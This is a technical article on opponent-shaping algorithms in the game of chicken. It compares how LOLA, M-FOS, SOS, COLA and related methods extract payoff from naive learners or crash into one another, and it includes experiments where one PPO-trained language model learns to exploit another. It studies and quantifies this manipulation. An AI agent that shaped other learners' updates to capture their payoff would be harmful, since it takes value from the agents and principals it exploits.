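LOLA also assumes that B is a naive learner. If B is another LOLA agent, A's prediction of B's update can have the wrong sign. At the coin flip, with η = 1, A expects B's log-odds to fall by 2.5, but they rise by 35 if B uses the same first-order rule and a learning rate of 1. The formula doesn't compare A's last prediction with what B then did, so A makes the same kind of prediction at the next update.

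LOLA's timing is wrong even if B is naive. LOLA models B's next step as a response to the policy A is now choosing, but as Letcher and colleagues point out, B can't see that policy until the step after. B's next step responds to A's old policy, which A can no longer change. A's new policy does influence B, but one update later than in LOLA's formula.

Finally, LOLA looks one step ahead. The parameter η is the step size A assumes for B, which may differ from B's real one. Hutter treats a large η as a rough way of looking several steps ahead, but it only lengthens a single step in B's current direction, whereas a real learner recalculates its direction after each step. LOLA goes straight because it predicts that B will concede immediately. It doesn't weigh early crashes against later wins, because its objective contains only the payoff after one predicted step.

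### M-FOS and LOQA

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), introduced by Lu and colleagues, learns from experience how to shape the opponent instead of using the formula. It treats a whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. A second-level policy, the meta-policy, observes the situation and makes that choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm trains the meta-policy to maximise the total payoff over many of the opponent's updates (100 in the matrix games), so both early crashes and later wins count.

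M-FOS doesn't need derivatives of the opponent's learning rule or knowledge of the opponent's payoffs, but it must practise repeatedly against opponents that start from fresh policies and learn the way its later opponents will. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes a version that observes all the agents' policy parameters from one that observes only their past play. Lu and colleagues used the first in their matrix games, including chicken, and the second in the coin game, where the policies were large neural networks.

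"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" gives matching pennies as an example of what longer foresight can add. Against a naive learner, LOLA drifted towards the equilibrium and won 0.02 per round, while M-FOS led the learner in a cycle, staying a step ahead, and won 0.20. Longer foresight can add less in chicken, because always going straight already brings a shaper close to its maximum payoff in the long run.

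*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) models the opponent but not its learning step. The agent assumes that the opponent is a Q-learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated payoff. In a single round of chicken, B earns an average of 40 − 70x by going straight and 30 − 30x by swerving. Under this assumption, B goes straight with probability 1/(1 + e^(40x − 10)), which is 0.88 if x is 0.2 and 0.12 if x is 0.3. A can shape B by changing what B's actions earn, without predicting updates to B's parameters.

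In the LOQA algorithm itself, the shaper exerts this influence through its later moves. It learns to reply to the opponent's actions so that some yield higher payoffs than others, which in the prisoner's dilemma leads to something like tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues tested LOQA in that game and in the coin game, but not in chicken. The basic version uses the opponent's true value estimates, and they propose replacing these with the shaper's own guess. They also acknowledge that LOQA can't shape an opponent whose choices don't follow such estimates.

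## What the shaper gains and the learner loses

A shaper that wins at chicken gets T in nearly every round, and the learner gets S. With the drivers' payoffs, A gets 40 and B gets 0. A's gain, and the share of it that came from B, depend on what would have happened without shaping.

### Three baselines

Suppose each agent would have averaged a payoff of m without shaping, and that with shaping the shaper averages a and the learner averages b. The shaper gains a − m and the learner loses m − b. If both are positive, surplus capture is the smaller of the two, because that is the part of the shaper's gain that the learner's loss matches. Shaping has destroyed value equal to the difference if the loss is larger, and created that much value if the gain is larger.

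The definition takes m from two naive learners because the obvious alternative to a shaper is an ordinary learner. The mixed equilibrium and mutual swerving are also natural comparisons, but they give different results.

| Baseline | Payoff to each | Shaper's gain | Learner's loss | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 22.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 5 |
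| Mutual swerving | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Shaping only transfers payoff from the learner to the shaper in every game of chicken, compared with play between two naive learners. Whether a learner faces a shaper or another naive learner, one player ends up going straight and the other swerving, so the total payoff is T + S. A would have won half the time without shaping, so shaping changes the outcome only in the other half, when it moves T − S = 40 points from B to A. The average transfer is therefore (T − S)/2, or 20 points.

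Compared with mutual swerving, B loses three times as much as A gains. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, so this baseline is a poor guide to what two self-interested learners would otherwise have received. The baseline may be more realistic for language models that have never trained on the game. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents language models with risky situations built on simple games, both models cooperated in 77% of the chicken cases.

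In games such as hawk–dove, where the mixed equilibrium gives a lower payoff than two naive learners get on average, the entry in the last column of that row of the table would be negative.

These figures also leave out the crashes that happen while B is still learning. Take the learner from the earlier example that starts with ten imagined swerves and yields after four crashes. Over 100 rounds, A averages 37.2 and B averages −1.2. Compared with 20 each, A has gained 17.2 and B has lost 21.2, so the crashes have destroyed 4 points per round. (Two naive learners may crash at first too, so the true figure is probably a little lower.)

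### The total in hawk–dove

In hawk–dove, the players' payoffs sum to V unless there is a fight, and two naive learners average V/2 each, the same as two doves. Compared with either baseline, a shaper that makes its opponent play dove gains V/2 and the opponent loses V/2.

Shaping raises the pair's total payoff because it prevents the fights that occur in the mixed equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with a prize of 2, in which two hawks get −1 each. The stable mixture is half hawks and half doves, and everyone averages 1/2. If a shaper takes the whole prize every time, it gains 1.5 and the learner loses 0.5. Of the shaper's gain, 0.5 is surplus captured from the learner and 1 comes from avoided fights. In general, the total rises by V²/C, where V is the prize and C is the harm from losing a fight, but the learner is still worse off.

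The two experiments described next, from 2022 and 2025, use payoffs of this kind, so any drop in the total comes from crashes.

### An early tournament

In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared M-FOS with the naive learner, LOLA, and M-MAML, which chooses a good starting policy and then learns naively. Each kind of agent played against every kind, including its own. All except M-MAML started from random policies, and each pair made 100 updates. They calculated the expected payoffs exactly instead of sampling moves, and ran each experiment ten times. In their chicken matrix, the winner of a one-sided win gets 1 and the loser gets −1, while a crash gives each player −100.

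| Naive learner's opponent | Opponent's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | 0 | 0 |
| M-MAML | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −1.03 |

The most any agent could capture here is 1. M-FOS and LOLA both came close to that, but LOLA did very badly against other LOLA agents. M-MAML's only advantage was its choice of starting point, which gained it about a quarter of the maximum.

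The payoffs of M-FOS and the learner add up to −0.06. A crash gives the pair a combined payoff of −200, so they crashed in about three rounds out of 10,000. These crashes brought the learner's payoff slightly below its security payoff of −1.

Crashes are so rare because the penalty for them is so large. Suppose each policy is a single probability stored as log-odds, both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight, and the learner's step size is 1, as it was in the tournament. The learner's first update lowers its log-odds of going straight by 12.25, so it goes straight only about five times in a million before the shaper's first chosen policy can influence it.

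Two naive learners would both do this, and their gradients would then be so small that both would still be swerving after 100 updates. The average of 0 in the first row of the table therefore probably reflects mutual swerving rather than one winner and one loser. This doesn't affect the accounting, because both outcomes average 0 per agent. But it makes the tournament weak evidence that a shaper can teach a stubborn learner to yield, since this learner needed no teaching from most random starts.

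### Language models that learn from each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar comparison with language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and both learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. If both swerved, each got 2. If only one swerved, it got 1 and the other got 3. If they crashed, each got −5. The total without a crash is always 4, and the yielding threshold is 1/7.

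The models played episodes of 20 rounds. In each round, both received a short description of the payoffs and replied with a single letter for one of the two actions. A naive learner's prompt also included what both players had done in the previous round, and its parameters were updated after every episode. The shaper used a method called ShapeLLM. It played a trial of five episodes, with five games running in parallel, and was updated only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total payoff over all five episodes. Its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred since the trial began, which gave it indirect information about how its opponent was changing. After 200 to 300 rounds of training, each pair played 100 more games, and the scores below come from those games.

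| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shaper | Naive learner | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Shaper | Learner that at first swerves about 75% of the time | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper | Learner that at first swerves about 50% of the time | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| Shaper | Learner that at first swerves about 25% of the time | 2.95 | 1.05 |
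| Naive learner with richer observations | Naive learner | 2.60 | 1.38 |
| Naive learner with richer observations | Naive learner with other action letters | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The first row is an average over ten training runs, and each of the other rows is an average over five. All ten runs with two naive learners ended with one model going straight and the other swerving, and the average of 2.00 corresponds to five wins each. With only ten runs, the 95% interval is wide (±0.58), so the first player's true chance of winning could be from about 21% to 79%.

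The shaper gained 0.98 against a naive learner, and the learner lost 0.99. The total fell only from 4.00 to 3.99, so this was almost a pure transfer. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners scored 1 each, while the same method gave the shaper 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper gained 2.96 but the learner lost only 0.90, so most of the gain did not come at the learner's expense. The scores come from games played after training, so they leave out any crashes while the learner was learning to yield.

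Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the learner's starting policy by changing the letters that stood for the actions, which works because an untrained model picks some letters more often than others. They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for those that made the model swerve about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time at first. The shaper won against all three learners, and the one that initially swerved least lost only slightly less than the others.

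Most changes to the prompt also made little difference. But when the prompt listed the two actions in reverse order, both models began by swerving in about 99% of rounds and at first had little reason to try anything else. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore added a bonus for exploration. With this bonus, the shaper averaged 2.77 and the learner 1.23, though in one of the five runs the shaper never learned that going straight scored higher, and both models kept swerving. The shapers from the main experiment did as well in games of 50 and 100 rounds as in games of 20.

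### Was it the shaping?

The shaper saw more of the game's history than its opponent did, which alone might have explained its success. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a count of all outcomes so far in the current episode. This learner won four of five runs, but the letters in use had given it an initial advantage. In 40% of rounds at the start of training, it went straight while its opponent swerved. When they gave the opponent different letters, the initial advantage was reversed and the better-informed learner lost every run. The shaper averaged 2.99 against an opponent with those letters.

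This comparison also shows that a learner's loss can differ widely from the average. The opponent with the favourable letters got 3.00 against an ordinary learner, even a better-informed one, but 1.01 against the shaper. That loss of about 2 points per round is twice the average capture. An opponent with unfavourable letters would have lost most of the time anyway, so the shaper took much less from it.

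The shaper also differed from the learner in its learning rate, which was a tenth of the learner's in the main chicken experiment. A slow learner can win at chicken without any shaping, because the faster learner may give way first. The test with richer observations used the ordinary learning rate, so it can't rule out this explanation. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper became sharply more aggressive early in training, which a slow learner facing a bold opponent would not do. A slow naive learner in the shaper's place would be the natural control. The shaper's settings also varied between experiments, while the chicken learners' did not, so the results show what a well-tuned shaper can do against an opponent with fixed settings.

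Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to exploit, and their agents could not talk to each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study in which nine models bargained over supply contracts, suggests that capability may not be a good guide. A model's developer was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's capability rank.

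### Experiments from 2026

No experiment from 2026 seems to repeat this one, in which one adapting language model exploits another in chicken. The closest experiments use either language models or learning agents, but not both.

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten open-weight models in single rounds of chicken, 300 times per pairing. The models could not learn from earlier rounds. One version of IBM's Granite model went straight in 96% of rounds and had the lowest score, 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Two other versions of Granite never went straight and had the two highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3. Going straight lowers a model's score if its opponents sometimes do so too and can't learn to stop. Mammadli and colleagues also had programs learn which model to field against an adapting opponent, but only the choice of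 model changed, not the models themselves.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, held a new tournament among learning agents that are not language models. Both agents get 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, which gives the pair 5 in total, one less than when both swerve. Agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds and updated between matches, and their policies could respond to the previous round. Two naive learners that split into a winner and a loser would average 2.5 per agent, and the published self-play scores imply that naive learners averaged at least 2.48.

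| Shaper | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff | Shaper's gain over 2.5 | Learner's loss from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| M-FOS | 3.91 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| POLA | 3.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| DUOS | 3.51 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| LOLA | 3.18 | 2.34 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

SHAPER, a successor to M-FOS, uses a single recurrent network. The versions of LOLA and POLA here estimate the opponent's policy from its moves. DUOS, which Lee and colleagues introduced, uses an update rule that another learning process discovered. It has access only to its own payoffs and the moves in its own matches, and the version in this tournament had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma.

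The first three shapers captured nearly 1.5, the most any agent can in this game. Their totals are slightly below 5, which means they crashed with the learner in at least 2% of rounds.

LOLA outscored the learner by 0.84 points per round, but the learner got only 0.16 less than it would have against another naive learner. The rest of LOLA's gain came from a higher combined score of 5.52, which is possible only if both agents swerved in at least 52% of rounds. The gap between the two agents' scores is therefore a poor measure of surplus capture, because it doesn't show what the learner would have got otherwise.

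The losses look much worse if the two agents would otherwise have swerved every time. Each would then have received 3, so M-FOS gained 0.91 and the learner lost 2.02, and more than half of the learner's loss benefited neither agent.

### Is the learner wronged?

One might object that the learner has no complaint, since B does the best it can by swerving once A is certain to go straight. Lu and colleagues make a similar point about extortion strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. These give the extortioner the larger share of any gains from cooperation, but it is still in a learner's interest to cooperate.

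This is nearly true of B's final policy, but less true of its play while learning. In both tournaments, the learner facing M-FOS averaged slightly less than its security payoff (−1.03 instead of −1, and 0.98 instead of 1), so it would have done better to swerve from the start.

More importantly, the objection compares B's two actions while holding A's behaviour fixed, but B's loss comes from the change in A's behaviour. Against a naive learner, B would have had an even chance of ending up as the one who goes straight. That chance was worth 20, and B loses it when it faces a shaper, even if yielding is then its best choice.

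The reply shows that B has lost something, but not that B had a right to it, since nobody promised B a naive opponent. B would lose just as much to an agent that always went straight because of a programming error, and few people would say that agent had wronged B. The chance also need not be even in any particular case, as the experiment with different letters showed, but even odds are the natural estimate for two similar learners before anyone knows which side the starting conditions favour.

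B's good replies also make A's behaviour profitable. Lee and colleagues trained another version of DUOS on chicken, and it learned to yield to opponents that go straight. Against M-FOS it earned 0.98 per round, while the version trained on the prisoner's dilemma, which did not yield, earned 0.11. But yielding also helped raise M-FOS's average score across the tournament from 1.60 to 2.31, and DUOS fell from first place to third even though its own average score rose.

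Whether B is doing as well as it can depends also on whether A might change its behavior. Lu and colleagues note that an agent that knew its opponent could adapt might in principle overcome extortion by punishing it. In chicken, B would have to refuse to yield until A did, which a naive learner never considers. A learner that did consider it would also be a shaper, and A might likewise be holding out until it yielded.

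## What happens when two shapers meet

A shaper in chicken goes straight because it predicts that its opponent is about to give way. If the opponent is also a shaper, it makes the same prediction, so both go straight and crash. With the drivers' payoffs, two naive learners average 20 each, while two shapers that keep crashing get −30 each.

This can happen in a single update. Suppose A and B are the two first-order LOLA agents from the coin-flip example, with policies stored as log-odds and both rates set to 1. Each agent's update assumes the other will become more likely to swerve, but after one update both go straight almost every time. Either would gain 30 per round by swerving, but a policy this close to certainty has a gradient close to zero. Even if both agents then became naive learners, they would need about 50 trillion updates to return to going straight 50% of the time.

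The size of the steps matters as well as the wrong prediction. Suppose A and B keep the same look-ahead rate but take very small steps. If they are identical, both become bolder until each goes straight about 91% of the time, the point where the first-order push changes direction. They then crash in about 83% of rounds. But any small difference between them grows, as it does between two naive learners, until one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In this simple model, a lasting crash happens when the updates bring both agents close to always going straight before a difference between them has had time to grow.

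### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues called this kind of behaviour "arrogant" in 2018. Their example was not chicken but a tandem bicycle whose two riders face in opposite directions. A pedals with force x and B with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their payoffs are

U_A = 2x − (x + y)² and U_B = 2y − (x + y)².

Each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their forces don't cancel. A's naive gradient is 2 − 2(x + y), so two naive learners stop changing when x + y = 1. Their payoffs then add to zero.

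A LOLA rider expects that if it pushes harder, the other will ease off. This adds a shaping term of 4η(x + y), which is still positive at x + y = 1, so both riders push past that point. First-order LOLA can come to rest only where x + y = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). With η = 0.1, this is 4/3, and the riders lose an average of 4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues measured the same average loss in 300 runs. Exact LOLA is hardly better, since a formula that Hutter derived puts its resting point at about x + y = 1.31 for the same η.

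Letcher and colleagues designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) to prevent this. SOS starts from the LookAhead update, in which an agent anticipates the opponent's next step without trying to influence it, and adds the shaping term scaled by a number p between 0 and 1. Two rules set p at each update. One keeps p small enough that the combined update never points against the LookAhead update. The other shrinks p towards zero when the naive gradient is small, so shaping fades out near an equilibrium.

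With these rules, SOS riders averaged a loss of zero, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma SOS still learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. Letcher and colleagues also proved that SOS converges to stable equilibria from nearby starting points if its steps are small enough.

### Transparent drivers

Hutter (2020, revised 2021) tested both methods in chicken. The agents are transparent, meaning each can predict how the other will play against it. An agent either predicts its opponent's action and responds to it, or acts without predicting. If both always predicted, neither could finish, so each must act without predicting at least one time in a thousand.

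Four probabilities describe such an agent: the chance that it makes a prediction, the chance that it swerves if it makes none, the chance that it swerves if it predicts the other will swerve, and the chance that it swerves if it predicts the other will go straight. All four start close to 50%. For each look-ahead rate, Hutter did 100 runs of 1,000 updates, with both agents using that rate and a learning rate of 1.

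With exact LOLA and a low look-ahead rate, one agent always won, as with naive learners. At some intermediate rates, mutual swerving became the most likely outcome. This helped less in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, as measured by average payoffs in the final round.

| Look-ahead rate of both agents | Average payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff, chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
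| 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 23.9 | 19.7 |

Mutual cooperation gives each agent 30 in both games. Two naive learners would average 10 in the dilemma and 20 in chicken, so exact LOLA produced a large gain in the dilemma but no clear gain in chicken. The margin of error for the chicken figures is about 4 points, because a one-sided win gives the measured agent either 40 or 0. Occasional crashes may also have lowered the average. A crash gives each agent 50 points less than the average from a one-sided win, which cancels the gain from five rounds of mutual swerving.

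Two exact SOS agents did no better than naive learners. At every look-ahead rate, one agent won and the other lost, and each was about equally likely to win.

The first-order versions did much worse. At high look-ahead rates, two LOLA agents crashed, and so did two SOS agents. Hutter concludes that awareness of an opponent's learning can be harmful if each side expects the other to sensibly move out of the way.

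Hutter also tried a repeated game without transparency, in which agents with exact updates remember the previous round. Mutual swerving was more common in this game over a wide range of look-ahead rates. A policy that can respond to the other driver may therefore help, but the experiment changed several things at once. For instance, an agent also responds to its own last move, and every round counts towards its payoff.

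### Why SOS drives on

SOS failed in the situation it was meant to handle because its first rule compares its update with the LookAhead gradient rather than the naive gradient. When both drivers are going straight, the naive gradient points towards swerving. But the LookAhead gradient can point towards going straight, because it is calculated as if the other driver had already moved towards swerving. Hutter gives this explanation. A short calculation shows why the same rule worked in the tandem game.

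In the tandem game, the LookAhead gradient is the naive gradient multiplied by 1 − 2η. They point the same way when η is below 1/2, and Letcher and colleagues used 0.1. In chicken, if both drivers go straight with the same probability, the first-order LookAhead gradient is the naive gradient multiplied by 1 − ηD, where D = (T − R) + (S − P). D is 40 for the drivers, so the LookAhead gradient points the opposite way from the naive one once η passes 0.025. If policies are parameterized as log-odds instead of probabilities, the reversal happens at η = 0.4 when both drivers have a 50% chance of going straight, and at about 3.1 when both have a 90% chance.

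Suppose both agents go straight 90% of the time and η is 10. The naive gradient is −26, but the first-order LookAhead gradient is +58. SOS's update doesn't point against LookAhead. If a policy is a single number, the update must therefore have the same sign as the LookAhead gradient, so SOS pushes towards going straight whatever the value of p.

The exact LookAhead gradient is also positive in this example, but only +10, which is what a driver gains by going straight when the other is certain to swerve. This smaller gradient may explain why Hutter's exact SOS agents did not crash. Their strategies probably had time to diverge, so that one of them yielded.

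None of this contradicts the convergence proof, which requires small steps. SOS has the same weakness at higher look-ahead rates in the tandem game, where Willi and colleagues found that it diverged at a rate of 1.

### LOLA against itself

The 2022 tournament by Lu and colleagues included several matches between agents that account for each other's learning. In their payoff matrix, each player loses 100 in a crash. If only one player swerves, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1.

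| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| LOLA | M-MAML | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| LOLA | M-FOS | 0.87 | −0.94 |
| LOLA | M-FOS with a learned starting policy | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds, since the two payoffs add up to zero in rounds without a crash. Against a naive learner, LOLA had earned 0.94. Lu and colleagues infer that LOLA keeps going straight whether or not its opponent swerves.

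M-FOS gave way to LOLA. It normally starts from a random policy, while LOLA is already going straight by the end of its first update. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS also learn its starting policy, it beat LOLA. The pair did worse together in that match. Their payoffs added up to −1, which corresponds to about one crash in 200 rounds. LOLA got −1.5, less than the −1 it could have guaranteed itself by always swerving.

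Two M-FOS agents hardly ever crashed. Each had trained first against naive learners and then increasingly against another M-FOS agent, so its training objective included the penalty for crashing into another shaper. LOLA's formula doesn't draw on any such experience. As with the naive learners in this tournament, the average doesn't show whether both agents swerved or one of them won.

### What consistency adds

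Two LOLA agents each mistake the other for a naive learner. An obvious remedy is to make their models of each other correct. Willi and colleagues made this idea precise. Let f_A and f_B be the rules that give the two agents' updates for any pair of policies. The rules are consistent if

f_A(θ_A, θ_B) = η · ∂U_A(θ_A, θ_B + f_B(θ_A, θ_B))/∂θ_A,

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. In words, each agent takes the best small step given the other's actual update rule, including the way in which that rule responds to its own policy. Willi and colleagues use the same number for the look-ahead rate and the learning rate.

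One way to look for consistent rules is to add layers of prediction, an approach called higher-order LOLA, or HOLA. A second-order agent expects to face a LOLA agent, a third-order agent expects to face a second-order one, and so on. ("Order" here counts layers of prediction, whereas in "first-order LOLA" it refers to the linear approximation.) If the updates converge as layers are added, the limit is consistent under mild conditions.

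Two shapers may not settle down. In the tandem game, naive learners stay put when x + y = 1. Starting from that point with a look-ahead rate of 1, LOLA increases its force by 4, second-order LOLA by 12 and third-order LOLA by 28.

COLA, the method Willi and colleagues propose, avoids the layers. It trains two neural networks to output the agents' updates and adjusts them until the two sides of the equation above agree as closely as possible over a wide range of policies. The agents then use the trained networks as their learning rules.

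COLA can behave arrogantly even when its predictions are right. On the tandem with a look-ahead rate of 1, one consistent pair of rules has both riders change their force by 1 − (x + y)/2. They come to rest at x + y = 2, where their average loss is 2, compared with 0 at x + y = 1. There, each rider correctly predicts that the other will not change force. Rider A would gain by easing off if B's force stayed the same, but B's rule would make up half of any reduction, so A has no reason to ease off. The same is true for B.

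Willi and colleagues also proved that, at any look-ahead rate, consistent rules that are linear in x and y preserve at most one of the tandem game's many equilibria. Researchers had previously attributed LOLA's arrogance to its false model of the opponent. But an agent that correctly predicts how its opponent will respond to pressure still has a reason to apply it, and Willi and colleagues conclude that opponent shaping stays arrogant even if the model is right. They call this a fundamental open problem.

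Willi and colleagues had each method play chicken against itself, using the same payoffs as Lu and colleagues. At high look-ahead rates, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed, while exact LOLA, HOLA, COLA and competitive gradient descent (CGD) swerved. In CGD, each player makes its equilibrium move in a simplified local version of the game. Willi and colleagues proved that CGD amounts to many layers of LookAhead, so it is not a shaper.

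COLA's good result here is weak evidence that consistency helps, because agents trained with inconsistent methods also swerved. Willi and colleagues measured how far each method's updates were from satisfying the consistency equation, with zero meaning perfect consistency.

| Method, at a look-ahead rate of 0.5 | Inconsistency | Result in chicken |
|---|---|---|
| COLA | 0.03 | swerved |
| SOS | 475 | crashed |
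| CGD | 2,330 | swerved |
| HOLA with four layers | 4,320 | swerved |

SOS crashed while CGD and HOLA did not, even though SOS was more consistent than either. The linear approximation looks like a better explanation for the crashes than inconsistency. First-order LOLA and SOS both rely on it for shaping, and it is the only difference between first-order and exact LOLA. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because CGD also uses a linear approximation and didn't crash.

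### Two results for LOLA

Lu and colleagues report that LOLA crashes when it plays itself, while Willi and colleagues report that exact LOLA swerves. If both used exact LOLA, these results would be hard to reconcile, because the experiments were otherwise very similar. Both used the same payoffs and drew the agents' starting log-odds from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

Memory probably doesn't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues list a discount factor for later rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies but not in chicken, which suggests that their chicken agents played single rounds. Willi and colleagues draw the updates in chicken as arrows on a plane, which implies one number per player. The step sizes did differ, since Lu and colleagues used 1 and the high rate in Willi and colleagues' chicken plot was 0.5.

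The form of the update is a more promising explanation. Lu and colleagues print the exact formula, but they take the opponent's gradient with respect to the wrong player's parameters, so the formula may not match what their program did. Their remark that LOLA usually goes straight after a single update fits the first-order rule better. If both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight and use a step size of 1, one first-order update raises their log-odds of going straight by 144, which makes it nearly certain, while one exact update raises them by only 0.25, which brings the probability to 56%.

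The two rules also lead to very different scores. Suppose A starts at 70% and B at 30%, again with a step size of 1.

- **First-order LOLA:** both agents go straight almost every time after one update and stay there. Over 100 updates they average about −99.
- **Exact LOLA:** both agents become bolder for about a dozen updates, until nearly every round is a crash. After about 17 updates, one of them abruptly gives way. They average about −12 over the 100 updates, and close to zero once one has yielded.

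The reported −85.96 is much closer to the first-order figure. A step size of 0.5 doesn't change the pattern for exact LOLA. If the agents start at 73% and 27%, one gives way after about eight updates. The LOLA agents in the tournament therefore probably used the first-order rule, although a few worked examples can't establish this and checking the program would settle it.

It is also unclear whether "swerve" means that one agent swerves under exact LOLA or that both do. Willi and colleagues describe swerving as an outcome that both players prefer to a crash. In both worked examples, only one agent swerves and the other wins. With these payoffs, an average near zero is consistent with either possibility. If only one agent swerved, exact LOLA avoided a lasting crash but did not lead to cooperation, which is also what Hutter's chicken averages suggest.

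### Agents that reason in levels

In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) study agents that differ in how many steps of reasoning they attribute to their opponent. A 2026 revision of the paper includes matches in repeated chicken against LOQA, which Aghajohari and colleagues had not tested in that game. Each player gets 0 if both swerve and −4 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −2 and the other gets 1, so the yielding threshold is 1/3.

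A level-0 agent is an ordinary Q-learner that ignores its opponent. A level-1 agent counts its opponent's past actions and responds to their frequencies. A level-2 agent assumes its opponent is at level 1, predicts what it would do, and responds to that. A type-inferring agent keeps several models of its opponent and gives more weight to those that have correctly predicted the opponent's actions. The other opponent in these matches, WoLF-PHC, is an older learning rule that adapts slowly when doing well and quickly when doing badly.

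| Agent | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | WoLF-PHC | The agent yields |
| Level 2 | WoLF-PHC | The opponent yields |
| Level 0 | LOQA | The agent yields |
| Level 1 | LOQA | The agent yields |
| Level 2 | LOQA | Both go straight |
| Type-inferring | LOQA | The agent yields |

Gallego and colleagues report the same pattern with POLA in place of LOQA. They describe the match between LOQA and the level-2 agent as a clash of two shapers. By the definition used here, the level-2 agent is closer to LookAhead, because it predicts its opponent's move and responds to it without trying to change how the opponent learns. A crash can therefore happen with only one shaper, if the other agent confidently expects that shaper to yield.

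The level-2 agent doesn't learn from the crashes because its predictions ignore LOQA's actual moves. It predicts that LOQA will do what a level-1 player would do against an opponent that usually goes straight, which is swerve. Each crash adds to the level-2 agent's own record of going straight, which strengthens its prediction that LOQA will swerve next time.

The type-inferring agent compares its opponent models with LOQA's behaviour and identifies LOQA as an opponent that always goes straight. It therefore swerves and gets −2, the most it can get against such an opponent, while LOQA gets 1. This avoids the crash, but the agent settles for its security payoff and LOQA has no reason to change.

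Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed level of reasoning is best, because the level-2 agent beats WoLF-PHC but crashes into LOQA. They used a simplified version of LOQA that stores its values in a table and calculates averages exactly. They report that the results hold for different settings of LOQA's learning rate and randomness. They did not pair two LOQA agents with each other.

The 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues contains another severe clash. The version of DUOS that earned 0.11 per round against M-FOS must have crashed in at least 89% of rounds, because a crash paid 0 and every other outcome paid at least 1. M-FOS almost never crashed against another M-FOS agent in the 2022 tournament, but it had trained for that opponent.

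## When it pays to field a shaper

The person or organisation that fields an agent, called its principal, usually chooses the agent's learning rule. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, call this kind of choice a learning game. Each principal submits a learning algorithm before play begins, without seeing the other's, and receives whatever that algorithm earns on average.

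Suppose two principals can each field a naive learner or a shaper, and the agents play for the drivers' payoffs. Two naive learners average 20 each. If we ignore the crashes before the learner yields, a shaper gets 40 against a naive learner, and the learner gets 0. Two shapers each hold out for the other to yield, and if they crash in every round, both get −30.

| | Other fields a naive learner | Other fields a shaper |
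|---|---|---|
| **Field a naive learner** | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| **Field a shaper** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Principals choosing which agent to field are playing another game of chicken. Each does better with a shaper if the other fields a naive learner, and better with a naive learner if the other fields a shaper.

The second part holds only because a crash is worse than being shaped. In the tandem game, Hutter found that a principal did better fielding LOLA than SOS, whichever the other principal fielded, but that both did better when both fielded SOS than when both fielded LOLA. The principals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and we expect both to field LOLA.

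### The break-even share

Suppose a principal's agent meets opponents at random, and a share σ of them are shapers. A naive learner averages 20(1 − σ) and a shaper averages 40(1 − σ) − 30σ. These are equal when σ is 0.4, so a shaper is the better choice only if fewer than 40% of opponents are shapers.

In general, let m be the average payoff of two naive learners, a what a shaper gets against a naive learner, b what the naive learner gets, and c what a shaper gets against another shaper. The break-even share is

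σ* = (a − m) / ((a − m) + (b − c)).

This threshold is calculated in the same way as the yielding threshold, but with the principals' payoffs instead of the drivers'. It is higher than the drivers' threshold of 1/4 because a shaper gains 20 more than a naive learner would against a naive opponent, while a driver gains only 10 by going straight against a swerver.

If many principals copied whichever choice was earning more, the share of shapers would settle at 40%. Everyone would then average 12 points, compared with 20 if nobody could field a shaper. The 8-point loss comes from the 16% of matches in which two shapers meet.

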